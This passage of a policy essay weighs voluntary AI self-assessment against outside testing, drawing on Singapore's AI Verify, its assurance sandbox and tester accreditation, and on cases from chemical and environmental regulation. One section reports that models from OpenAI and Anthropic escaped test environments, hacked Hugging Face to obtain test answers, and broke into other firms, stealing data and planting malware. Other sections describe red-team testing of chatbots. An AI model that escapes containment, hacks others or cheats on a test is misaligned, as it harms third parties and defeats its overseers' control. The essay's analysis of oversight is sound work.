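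X0PA AI advertises its product as "AI VERIFY certified" and as the only hiring platform with this certification. On its homepage, the company says the framework validates that its systems "meet rigorous standards". The government describes AI Verify much more modestly, and in the standards bodies' terms a self-test can lead at most to a declaration. The Foundation's accounts of the toolkit mention a report that a company generates, but no certificate.

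X0PA's model may be fair, and the company may have run every test, but an employer who reads "certified" will probably assume that someone outside the company checked the model and could have failed it.

Regulators can use consumer-protection law against some claims of this kind, as they did with TRUSTe. In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with TRUSTe, which had told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. The FTC alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, or less than $200 for each check it allegedly missed.

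The FTC could compare a specific promise by TRUSTe with the company's records. A vendor that falsely claimed to have tested its model every year would be in a similar position to TRUSTe. Saying "We used AI Verify" is much safer for the vendor, because it is true even after a single run with terrible results. Showing customers only the best of five runs carries a risk somewhere in between. American law can treat a misleading omission as deception, but a regulator would first have to learn about the other four runs. TRUSTe's missed checks went on for about six years.

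Singapore's Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act also covers false claims, but it protects only individual consumers. An employer that bought hiring software because of an exaggerated claim would have to rely on its contract or on the general law of misrepresentation. Job applicants would be in an even weaker position, since they didn't buy the software and may never have seen the claim.

The law is most useful where companies make precise claims. If vendors had to name the model version, date, measure and number of runs whenever they advertised a test, proving a claim false would be much easier.

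### What outsiders knew about the 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during the companies' own tests. The incidents were unrelated to AI Verify, but outsiders depended on the companies to find out what had gone wrong.

In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) describe how a group of OpenAI models, one of them already in public use, escaped from a closed test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the internet. The models then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity, and OpenAI said it had noticed too.

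After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records. It found that, months earlier, a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access and Anthropic's models had hacked three other firms. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another. Nobody had noticed these break-ins at the time.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed at the time | Hugging Face and, by its own account, OpenAI | Nobody |
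| How the developer learned of it | It noticed the activity | It searched its records after OpenAI's announcement |
| When the public learned of it | July 2026 | July 2026, months after the break-ins |

Before July, Anthropic had said nothing about break-ins because it hadn't looked for any. Its silence was honest but was not evidence of safety, though an outsider might have concluded that there hadn't been any break-ins. This is the problem in Dye's model, where outsiders can't tell a company with no incidents from one that hasn't searched for them or one that is hiding them.

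The disclosures fit the rest of the model less well. Both companies published bad news that they could have withheld, at least for a while. OpenAI had less choice, because Hugging Face already had evidence of the attack and could have gone public. Anthropic's decision is harder to explain by self-interest alone, although a company may prefer to announce a failure before someone else discovers it, and a rival had just set an example.

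Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public has no way to know about incidents that companies keep quiet, and that no independent institution would have uncovered the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification of AI, and their article supports a bill in Congress to license outside verifiers. Their argument is stronger for Anthropic's incidents than for OpenAI's, where the victim noticed the attack. But outsiders can't rely on victims to raise the alarm, since the three companies in Anthropic's case evidently didn't.

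Companies could make their silence more informative without waiting for a law. Every three months, a developer could state which test logs it had searched, up to what date, and how many break-ins it had found, even if the number was zero. Outsiders could then tell which companies had looked. The statement would also be precise enough for a regulator to check against the logs.

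## Do companies that assess themselves behave better?

Self-testing is not assurance theater if it leads companies to repair their systems. To show that it does, its defenders need evidence that those systems end up better than they would have been without self-testing.

The public evidence on AI Verify is mostly testimony. On its page for the toolkit, the AI Verify Foundation quotes X0PA, which praises the "clear and actionable insights", and Singapore Airlines, which calls the toolkit "a great starting point". The longer user stories are more informative because both companies describe changes they made. But the testimonials and stories don't measure a system before and after testing, or compare users with similar companies that didn't test. The Foundation's page for prospective users doesn't mention any measurement of the toolkit's effect on the systems tested.

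Testimony has some value. If engineers say that a fairness metric led them to drop an input from a model, it probably did. But they can't know whether a colleague would have spotted the same problem later without the toolkit. Companies that learned nothing from AI Verify are also less likely to write about it.

### Who volunteers?

A comparison between users and non-users of the toolkit could easily mislead, because companies choose whether to test. Suppose there are 1,000 lenders, half of them careful and half careless. Without the toolkit, 10% of the careful lenders and 40% of the careless ones have unfair models. In the first case below, 80% of careful lenders and 20% of careless lenders use the toolkit, and it has no effect. In the second case, 20% of careful lenders and 80% of careless lenders use it, and it halves the share of unfair models among its users.

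| | Useless toolkit, mostly careful users | Useful toolkit, mostly careless users |
|---|---|---|
| Users with unfair models | 80 of 500 (16%) | 85 of 500 (17%) |
| Non-users with unfair models | 170 of 500 (34%) | 80 of 500 (16%) |

Someone who only compared the two groups would conclude that the useless toolkit works very well and that the useful one does nothing.

Either well-behaved or badly behaved companies might be more likely to volunteer for self-assessment. Websites with TRUSTe privacy seals were less trustworthy than average, and a similar pattern appeared among American chemical companies that joined a voluntary industry program.

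### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

After the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, the US chemical industry had a serious reputation problem. By 1990 only 14% of the public had a favourable opinion of it, down from 30% in 1980. Its main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care in 1989. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices, and every member had to adopt it.

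Like AI Verify's process checks, the codes described what a company should have in place but let it set its own targets. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could satisfy this by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year and sent the results, signed by the chief executive, to the association. No third party had to verify the results. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association hadn't expelled any company for falling short.

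King and Lenox could check what happened to pollution because American law requires factories above a certain size to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals. They used reports for the years 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected from a facility of the same size in the same industry.

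Firms were more likely to join if they polluted heavily for their sector, were in a dirtier sector, were larger or had a well-known name. After joining, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation in yearly improvement.

King and Lenox also ran a stricter test, which compared each firm with itself, and found no significant effect in either direction. The data were limited, because only firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996 could show a change, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. They therefore warn against asserting too strongly that the programme slowed its members' progress, but are more confident that it didn't speed it up.

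The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period. From 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 points among members. Many members could therefore have given honest testimonials about how much cleaner they had become since joining, even though reductions sped up more among non-members.

The study has some weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more thoroughly than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The figures cover only toxic releases, but the codes also dealt with worker safety and emergency planning, where members may have done better. The main statistical model explained only about 7% of the variation in firms' yearly improvement, so most of that variation came from factors outside the model.

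Later researchers tried to correct for selection, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They predicted whether a firm would take part in Responsible Care partly from whether it had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. A firm that joined the association in 1980 can't have done so for the benefits of a programme launched in 1989. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants. Plants were cutting pollution by about 4% a year on average, so the increase amounts to between three and four years of lost progress. The method assumes that early membership had no other connection with later pollution, but long-standing members may have differed from newcomers in ways the data don't show.

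King and Lenox suggest that a programme for reducing pollution could increase it because membership worked like insurance. After an accident, a member could show that it had followed accepted practice, so it had less to fear from campaigners and courts and less reason to spend money on prevention. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each firm to leave the effort to others.

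These results apply to the programme as it was before 2002. That year, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (The Duke Chronicle, 2002). King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that, according to a federal government report, the research had played a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

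### Companies that report their own violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers a more encouraging case. Under its Audit Policy, launched in 1995, the EPA reduces or waives the penalty for a company that finds it has broken an environmental rule, reports the violation within 21 days, fixes it (usually within 60 days), and takes steps to prevent a repeat. The policy excludes repeat offences and violations that caused serious harm. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under it between 1997 and 2003.

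Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that reported their own violations improved their compliance and environmental performance. They also found that regulators moved enforcement resources away from these companies, and concluded that the lighter treatment was justified.

An earlier version of the research is less encouraging. In a working paper also called *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) studied facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, using inspection records from 1991 to 2003 and reports of one-time toxic releases, such as those from ruptured or leaking tanks. Regular self-checks could plausibly prevent these releases. For example, a New Jersey regulator told them that storage tanks must have an earth wall around them large enough to contain a spill, and a company that maintains the wall can stop a leak from spreading.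 Releases did fall on average among facilities that had committed to self-policing, but the evidence was strong only for facilities with clean compliance records, and there was none for those with bad records.

Companies could seem to improve for two other reasons. A factory that reports itself after an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, whatever it does. Inspectors who visit less often will also find fewer violations, even if the factory hasn't changed. The figures on toxic releases are more convincing on this second point because they don't depend on inspections, although the companies supply them.

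The violations that companies chose to report may also have been fairly unimportant. *Big field, small potatoes* compared them with the violations that the EPA's ordinary enforcement uncovered. It described the reported violations as minor and questioned the agency's claim that the policy was a success. Some of the reported violations were paperwork failures, such as improperly labelling hazardous material, though others involved missing pollution controls.

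The EPA had surveyed participants and state regulators three years after the policy's launch. It reported high satisfaction and included anecdotes from companies that said the policy had helped them reduce risks. The AI Verify Foundation now publishes the same kind of evidence. The companies with good records were probably right that the EPA's policy had helped them, but the survey could not have shown that companies with bad records made no such gains.

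Regulators can affect whether a company keeps its promise to police itself. *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes Short and Toffel's research on hundreds of industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act and reports that Short found watching companies works better than warning them. But Short and Toffel also found that regulators inspect self-reporting companies less. If inspections help make companies follow through, rewarding them with fewer inspections could gradually undo the benefit. A regulator could reduce this risk by continuing to inspect some of them at random.

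### Why the programmes had different results

Companies gave up very little by joining Responsible Care, but a company that reports its own violation gives the regulator evidence against itself and must fix the fault. Toffel and Short argue that a voluntary act helps regulators pick out good companies only if bad companies would find it too burdensome to imitate. On this reasoning, the Audit Policy should attract companies that are fairly confident about the rest of their operations.

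| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | EPA Audit Policy | AI Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company hands over | A yearly self-assessment, to its trade association | A specific violation, to the regulator | Nothing, unless it chooses to |
| Must it fix what it finds? | It sets its own targets | Yes, usually within 60 days | No |
| Who can penalise it? | The association, which had expelled nobody | The EPA | Nobody, under the toolkit itself |
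| Measured effect | No improvement over non-members, and possibly harm | Improvement, mainly at facilities with good records | None reported by the Foundation |

AI Verify's incentives are closer to those of Responsible Care, but its technical tests could still make it more useful than the chemical industry's codes were. A manager who sees a large fairness gap has learned something specific about the product, whereas a chemical company could complete its yearly self-assessment without learning anything new about its emissions.

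The threat of outside action probably matters too. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's own safety body, which another researcher judged highly successful. That body could rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to deal with uncooperative members. In one case, the safety body showed the commission its assessment of a plant, and the commission ordered a shutdown. A Singaporean bank that uses AI Verify already has a financial regulator that might ask about its credit model, but a small vendor of hiring software may have no comparable regulator.

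The studies also measured different things. Self-checks are well suited to catching problems like a leaking tank, which is cheap to fix and which the company doesn't want anyway. They are less suited to cutting routine emissions, which can mean replacing a profitable process. Similarly, AI Verify might be quite good at getting lenders to fix a mislabelled column in their data, but much worse at getting them to abandon a profitable but unfair model.

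Other research on voluntary environmental programmes better supports the pessimists. Toffel and Short's working paper reports that most studies found little connection between taking part and measurable improvement, though some programmes with monitoring and certification helped. It also quotes Darnall and Sides's 2008 meta-analysis, which concluded that "participants do not improve their environmental performance over nonparticipants".

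### Did AI companies keep their promises to the White House?

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to red-team their own models before release, protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft, and publish reports on their models' capabilities and limitations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the companies had kept these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

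They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the commitments. One indicator is whether a company takes steps to protect children. The researchers then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool. A company scored 1 if they found enough evidence that it had met the indicator and 0 if they didn't.

| | Score |
|---|---|
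| OpenAI (highest) | 83% |
| Average of the 16 companies | 53% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13% |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17% |

The scores measure how much public evidence there is that companies kept their promises, which could be quite different from how many they kept. Companies had agreed to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. Eleven of the 16 scored zero for protecting model weights, but a company with excellent security might not want to publish details that could help thieves. Some of the eleven also do little model development, so the commitment hardly applied to them. Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

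A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed a company's behavior. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%. They may have done more because they signed, or they may already have been testing their models and publishing the results. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making such commitments report what they did to meet each one, partly so that outsiders can tell whether signing made a difference.

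Still, the low scores count against the companies to some extent. Some of the richest companies in the world had made well-known promises to a government, and all but Apple had over a year to publish a paragraph about each promise. Most could have revealed more without harming their security. If they provide so little evidence when the White House is watching, it seems optimistic to expect much more from an ordinary company that fills in a checklist in private.

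### Australia's trial of a self-assessment tool

From September to November 2024, the Australian government tested an AI self-assessment tool. Officials from 21 agencies that volunteered used a draft questionnaire to assess their AI projects. The first three of its eleven sections covered the project's purpose, benefits and main risks. If the official rated every risk as low, the assessment could end there with an executive's approval.

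Nearly two-thirds of survey respondents said the tool had helped them identify risks that existing processes would have missed, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*. About half found the process useful for ensuring responsible use of AI. The newly identified risks included problems with fairness, transparency and explainability, according to a summary of the pilot (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025).

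This is better evidence than a handful of testimonials, because the agency asked everyone the same questions and reported the unfavourable answers too. But it measured opinions, and only among agencies that had volunteered. The agency didn't check whether officials then changed their projects, or whether similar projects without the tool turned out worse. It was also evaluating its own product, and it acknowledges that there were few participants, some didn't complete the survey, and the trial was too short for thorough assessments. Most projects were low-risk and at an early stage, so many assessments ended after the third section, and the pilot shows little about how the tool would work on a system that could do serious harm.

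The pilot revealed a weakness in the questionnaire. Officials had to rate each risk as it would stand after their planned safeguards, so an official who was too optimistic about the safeguards could rate everything low and skip the remaining eight sections. In the survey, 43% of responses mentioned the risk assessment as a difficult part, and some participants said that officials "don't know what they don't know". The agency now plans to have officials rate the risks before safeguards. Trying out the tool led to this useful correction to the questionnaire, but that doesn't necessarily improve any AI system.

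### How to measure AI Verify's effect

A randomised trial would deal with the selection problem. IMDA could recruit companies willing to use AI Verify, offer free help with it now to half of them, chosen by lottery, and offer the rest the same help a year later. The two groups would then have about the same mix of careful and careless companies. Independent testers would measure every company's system at the start and end of the year, using data and measures the companies hadn't chosen.

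The researchers should compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't, including companies that ignored it. Otherwise selection would creep back in, since careless companies might be the first to drop out. Suppose 25% of the first group had unfair models at the end of the year, against 30% of the second, and that 70% of the first group and 20% of the second had used the toolkit. The offer reduced unfair models by 5 percentage points, but it changed the behaviour of only half the companies. If the offer made a difference only by getting companies to use the toolkit, the effect on that half was

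$$\frac{30\% - 25\%}{70\% - 20\%} = 10 \text{ percentage points}$$

It would be hard to recruit enough companies. The researchers would need about 1,250 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 25% at the usual significance level. That is far more than the number known to have shown interest in AI Verify's pilot. A trial could use fewer companies if it measured the size of each fairness gap instead of classifying models as fair or unfair. A large bank could also run its own trial by testing a random half of its models, but engineers might use what they learned from the tested models to improve the others, which would hide part of the effect.

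The researchers would have to keep track of systems that companies delayed or abandoned. If a lender dropped a bad model after testing it, the toolkit would have worked, but the model would be missing from the final measurements. The companies would also know that independent testers were coming back. Given what Short found about watching companies, this might improve the systems in both groups and make the toolkit look less useful than it is. The researchers could warn only some companies in each group about the second visit to measure the warning's effect.

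If a lottery were impossible, researchers could look for differences in policy that companies didn't choose. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* does this for pollution by comparing American states that offered companies different incentives to report their own violations. Singapore has no states to compare, but it could introduce free testing help in one industry before another and compare how systems in the two industries changed.

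## What changed when Singapore brought in outside testers?

A company can run AI Verify itself or hire an outsider to do it. In February 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation started the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which required each application to be tested by a different organisation from the one that built or deployed it. The pilot ran until May 2025 and brought together 17 organisations with generative AI applications and 16 specialist testing firms.

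The organisers wanted to learn how to test applications rather than grade them. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), they aimed to gather material for future testing standards, lay the foundations of a market for outside assurance, and guide the development of testing software. They "sought no access to the actual results", so they know how the testers worked but not necessarily how many of the 17 applications did badly.

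### The Pilot

Twelve of the applications were for an organisation's own staff, and five were for customers or the public. Standard Chartered had one that drafted emails to wealthy clients, for example, and an insurer had a chatbot that answered questions about road safety. Nine applications were in full use, seven were in beta or open only to selected users, and one was still in testing. Twelve had a person in the workflow who could catch mistakes.

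Five of the "deployers" were vendors that planned to sell their applications to other businesses. One of them, MIND Interview, makes software that screens job candidates. A vendor like this can benefit from saying that an outside firm has tested its product, whatever the test found.

Each deployer decided which risks mattered most to it, and then the deployer and its tester chose some of them to test. These decisions took up much of the time, so most testers ran only a few hundred test cases. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours on the whole exercise, over two to four weeks. Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or generating suitable test data.

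The Pilot suggests that outside testers can examine more than a finished product's outputs if the company lets them. Changi General Hospital, for example, has an application that summarises a patient's medical reports and recommends follow-up checks under a standard guideline. The testing firm SoftServe compared the application's final answer with a human expert's. It also checked whether the application had extracted the right facts from the reports, and what those facts would lead to under the guideline's decision tree. Suppose a report mentions three polyps and the application recommends the checks for two. The extra tests would show whether it had misread the report or misapplied the guideline, so the hospital would know which problem to fix.

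Invited testers still faced confidentiality, privacy or security restrictions in five cases, and in four they lacked detailed records of what happened inside the application.

The Pilot also informed official guidance, and may be the source of the mistaken figure of 10,000 prompts for catching rare failures in IMDA's Starter Kit. The same figure appears in the Pilot's report, in a guest article by a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI. Specialist testers can make basic statistical errors too, and this one was still in the final kit that IMDA published in January 2026.

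### How the Sandbox works

The organisers turned the Pilot into a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. An application goes through it in five steps:

1. The company submits its interest, and the organisers assess the submission.
2. The organisers introduce deployers and testers to each other, based on their objectives, scope and preferences.
3. The two sides choose each other through commercial discussions.
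4. The tester tests the application, and the pair writes a case study, all within three months.
5. The organisers publish the case study.

To be accepted for testing, an application must normally use a large language model or a multimodal model, and it must be live or being prepared for launch. It must also add to what the organisers know, for example by involving a new type of application or risk. These criteria are sensible for research, but they mean that the tested applications are not a representative sample of those in use.

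Under IMDA's guide for participants, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), test results stay confidential to the deployer and the tester unless one of them asks to share them with a regulator. Participants must publish some details in a set format, but "not actual test results". Regulators may observe unless the participant objects. Nobody certifies or approves the application at the end.

The organisers charge nothing for their help, but the tester may charge the deployer. When IMDA wrote the guide, it was working towards paying part of these fees. It planned to give the money to the deployer, so the deployer would still be the tester's customer.

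By May 2026 the scheme had covered 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). Roy Choudhury's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reported that this total goes back to February 2025, so it includes the Pilot's 17 applications, and the Sandbox had added 13 in about ten months. This is slow growth for a scheme that offers free introductions and publicity, although three months of work with an outside firm is a much bigger commitment than downloading a toolkit.

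Three deployers took part in both rounds: Changi General Hospital, Fourtitude and the technology company NCS. They presumably found the first test worthwhile. Each changed testers for the second. A deployer might switch because it disliked a strict tester or because it needed different skills. NCS, for instance, had an AI coding assistant tested in 2025 and a career guidance chatbot in 2026.

### What readers of the case studies learn

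The 30 case studies are much easier to find than real AI Verify reports. AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists them all, and 26 name the deployer. The other four describe it only as a high-tech manufacturer, a multinational insurer, a wealth management institution and a retailer. (The retailer may be FairPrice Group, since AI Verify Foundation's *Making AI assurance work in the real world* pairs it with the same testing firm for a public-facing chatbot.)

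When a deployer is named, outsiders learn that a particular company tested a particular product, which they rarely learn from AI Verify. But given the rule on results, they shouldn't expect to learn how the product did. Two case studies from the Pilot, both about customer-service chatbots, illustrate the problem.

| | Changi Airport's AskMax | Fourtitude's Assure.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Names the deployer | Yes | Yes |
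| Size of the test | About 27,000 hostile prompts, plus about 100 simulated conversations per topic | 68 basic prompts and 680 hostile versions of them |
| Numerical results | None | Only in "disguised" form |
| Specific failures | None | None |
| Pass threshold for the chatbot | None | None |
| Change made to the chatbot | None described, though the plan included improvements | None described |

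The airport's case is the more informative of the two because a reader can judge the quality of the testing. AskMax answers travellers' questions on topics such as check-in, shops and transport. Two firms tested it in different ways, according to AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025).

PRISM Eval, from Paris, tried to make AskMax give harmful answers. Its software wrote hostile prompts in six categories, such as hate and illegal activities, and refined them based on the answers. A language model scored each answer from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information. PRISM Eval counted a score of 3 or more as a successful attack.

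Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, simulated ordinary customers instead. It used three automated judges to look for invented facts, toxic language and needless refusals. It adjusted the judges over three or four rounds until their decisions matched criteria it had discussed with the airport. Its staff then checked a sample of conversations from every topic.

This is careful work, and a reader with some technical knowledge can spot its limits. The judge that looked for invented facts checked AskMax's answers against the airport's own knowledge base, which AskMax also uses. If the knowledge base gives the wrong time for the last train, AskMax will repeat the mistake and the judge will pass it. The case study describes the samples of 100 conversations as "statistically robust", but a test of that size would miss a fault that occurs in 1% of conversations about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

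A traveller still can't tell whether AskMax is safe. PRISM Eval sent it about 27,000 hostile prompts, but the public doesn't know how many worked. PRISM Eval measured the average number of steps needed to get a bad answer. There is no accepted standard for how many steps are enough, so the results had to be judged against internal expectations of quality.

PRISM Eval planned its work in three phases: a first test, improvements to the chatbot, and a second test to see whether the improvements had worked. The published account describes neither the improvements nor a comparison of the two tests, which is its most frustrating omission. Such a comparison would be the kind of evidence that AI Verify's user stories lack.

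Fourtitude's case is less informative. Assure.ai is a chatbot for utilities and public agencies in Malaysia, and Fourtitude worried that answers from a language model developed abroad might offend religious or racial groups there. AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) reports that the testing firm AIDX produced the 680 hostile versions by applying ten attack methods to each of 68 prompts from Fourtitude.

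Fourtitude had a good reason to supply the prompts, because AIDX found it hard to gather cultural knowledge specific to Malaysia. But this also let Fourtitude, the deployer, choose the subject of every question. If it overlooked a sensitive topic, all ten attacks would have missed it. Experts reviewed only high-risk answers that the automated scoring had marked as bad, so if the software wrongly passed a religious insult, no expert would have seen it.

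AIDX ran the same tests on the chatbot and on the bare language model underneath. This was a good idea because the difference shows how much Fourtitude's own safeguards add. For example, if 20% of the attacks worked on the bare model and 5% on the chatbot, the safeguards would be stopping three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The case study reports that the chatbot was safer, but the accompanying chart is a "disguised illustration" of the results, so readers can't tell whether the improvement was large or trivial. AIDX also planned to delete the test data and results at the end of the project, which would prevent anyone from checking them later.

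The testers' own publicity can leave out just as much. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* summarises its test of LawNet AI, which answers legal questions for users of the Singapore Academy of Law's research service. Resaro looked for wrong or incomplete answers, leaks of the system's instructions, and answers that changed when a user made a typing error. The summary includes useful lessons for other testers, such as the need to allow for court decisions that supersede older ones. But it gives no scores, so a lawyer who relies on LawNet AI can't learn from it how often the system gets the law wrong.

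Deployers have some good reasons for keeping results private. A list of successful attacks would help attackers, and a company that expects bad publicity might not volunteer at all. But deployers could publish totals without revealing the prompts. A statement such as "Of 680 attacks, 40 succeeded before we changed the filters and 6 afterwards" would help an attacker very little, and a customer would learn more from it than from either case study.

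### Accrediting the testers

The Foundation saw a problem for deployers seeking a good outside tester because nobody had clearly defined what a qualified AI testing firm was, according to *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), from Singapore's Economic Development Board. The testing firms wanted a definition too. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* records that participants in the Pilot asked for an accreditation scheme and for standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same system.

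Josephine Teo, now Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) on 18 May 2026. On 14 October the Foundation named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. They have relevant experience, having worked on 18 of the 30 published case studies between them.

A sixth firm, Asenion, had shown interest in May but wasn't in the first batch. Outsiders can't tell whether it failed, applied late or didn't apply.

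The Foundation set out what it would assess in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, published before the launch.

| Area | What the Foundation assesses |
|---|---|
| Technical ability | Whether the firm can provide the testing services it claims to, judged against guidance such as IMDA's Starter Kit |
| Good standing | The firm's track record, and its commitment to doing business in Singapore |
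| Finances | Whether the firm is financially sustainable |
| Operations | Whether it has the staff and systems to do the work |
| Business scope | Whether the services it declares match its real capabilities |

Firms pay no fee, so the Foundation doesn't earn money by approving them, unlike TRUSTe, which did so with its website seals. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which a firm has to reapply and meet the standards in force at that time. This is a sensible length, since the leading models change every few months.

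Accreditation covers only particular skills. Ng Cher Pong of IMDA said it doesn't mean a firm can test every type of AI system, AsiaOne reported. A firm accredited to test chatbots for harmful content may know little about agents that move money. Customers should therefore check both whether a firm is accredited and what its accreditation covers.

The Foundation also acknowledges that a test by an accredited firm covers only an agreed set of risks at one moment. It doesn't cover later updates or problems that arise when the application connects to other companies' systems. The organisation that buys the test is still responsible for deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

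The assessment would be more convincing if the Foundation gave every applicant the same application to test. It could build a chatbot with 20 deliberate faults and count how many each firm found. Customers would want to know if one firm found 18 and another found nine. This would also address the request for consistent results. Checking each firm's methods against guidance can't do that alone, since government institutes in three countries got different scores for the same model even though nobody doubted their competence.

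### How independent are the testers?

Neither the published criteria nor the list of requirements in AI Verify Foundation's launch notice includes a rule on independence or conflicts of interest. The Foundation may have put such rules in its agreements with the firms, but a customer can't tell from the criteria. At an event in May, a representative of Asenion said that accreditation would let testing firms prove that they are competent and that "there is independence", but the criteria support only the claim about competence.

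Rules are stricter for the related work of certifying how organisations manage AI. The international standard for these certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, bars them from giving specific advice to a company as a consultancy service, according to the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation board. Otherwise a certifier might later have to judge its own recommendations. BSI, the British standards body, sees a wider problem in the United Kingdom, where hundreds of firms offer AI assurance and AI developers provide many of these services themselves.

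AIDX, now an accredited tester, also offers training and consulting on AI safety. This isn't improper, and AI TAP's firms test applications rather than certify management systems. A tester that helps repair a chatbot may do its users more good than one that only reports its faults. But a customer who sees the results of a retest should know whether the firm that ran it also designed the repairs.

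Calling a tester "independent" can also obscure who pays them. Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) distinguishes professionals contracted by a developer or deployer from independent organisations such as universities and civil society groups. The Sandbox's testers are in the first group. They are separate from the deployer, which is all the Pilot's rule required, but they want to be hired again. The deployer also influences the test itself, as when Fourtitude supplied the prompts and Guardrails AI tuned its judges to criteria agreed with the airport.

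Resaro has a vote on the Foundation's governing committee. After the Pilot, a Resaro employee called for formal accreditation, and the Foundation then accredited Resaro in the first batch. Resaro tested three of the 30 applications and may well have earned its accreditation, and the committee may have no part in accreditation decisions. The Foundation could resolve the question of a conflict of interest by publishing who assesses the applicants and whether committee members take part.

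### How much of the theater charge remains?

Outside testers address part of the concern about assurance theater. A firm that tests many companies' products has its own reputation to protect and is less likely to share the developers' blind spots. It also knows how many times it ran the test, so the deployer can't pick the best of five runs without the tester knowing. If a bank gets an accredited tester's full results, including the number of runs and the failures, it has much better evidence than it would from an AI Verify report that the vendor produced alone.

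Most people, though, can see only the public case study, which typically includes who tested the application and how, but not what the tester found. A chatbot that resisted every attack and one that gave way to half of them could have almost identical case studies. If the results stay private, using an independent tester instead of the company itself makes little difference to anyone outside the deal.

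This matters because the publicity encourages trust anyway. The Foundation expects developers, deployers and end users to have "greater confidence" in AI that accredited firms have tested. But a system can fail a competent test, so confidence should depend on the result. The Foundation's warnings about remaining risk will probably reach fewer people than the news that a test took place. Guardrails AI's *Testing Changi Airport's Chatbot* (2025) shows that testers also stand to gain from the news, since a well-known airport is a good advertisement.

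The scheme probably does change some products. The hospital could use SoftServe's tests to identify which part of its application to fix, and the airport very likely learned something from the 27,000 attacks. If the deployers published what they changed, that would be strong evidence against the charge of theater. But as with AI Verify, outsiders have no measurements from before and after testing.

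Participation is still voluntary, so a company can stay away, or test its application privately first and apply only if the result is good. The compendium lists only completed case studies, so a company and tester that gave up halfway wouldn't appear in it. The organisers could reduce this problem by publishing how many tests began and how many ended in a case study.

IMDA and the Foundation also say openly that they want companies to use more AI. The Sandbox's first objective, according to the AI Verify Foundation's website, is to reduce "testing-related barriers" to the adoption of generative AI. In October, Ng said the new measures were meant to help organisations "adopt AI with greater confidence".

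This isn't necessarily a conflict, because a hospital that has found and fixed the faults in its software has good reason to be more confident. The organisers also can't soften results they never see, but they do choose which applications enter the Sandbox, and they publish the case studies. Sometimes the right response to a test is to abandon the product, which is good for patients or customers but doesn't help adoption. A published case study about a company that did this would be better evidence of the organisers' impartiality than one about another successful launch.

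## Would compulsory or independent checks do better?

Companies in Singapore choose and pay the accredited testers who examine their products. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired their pollution auditors the same way until economists and the state regulator changed the arrangement for about half of the factories in a study. The experiment provides some of the best evidence on whether outside checks work when the inspected company pays for them.

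### An experiment with pollution auditors

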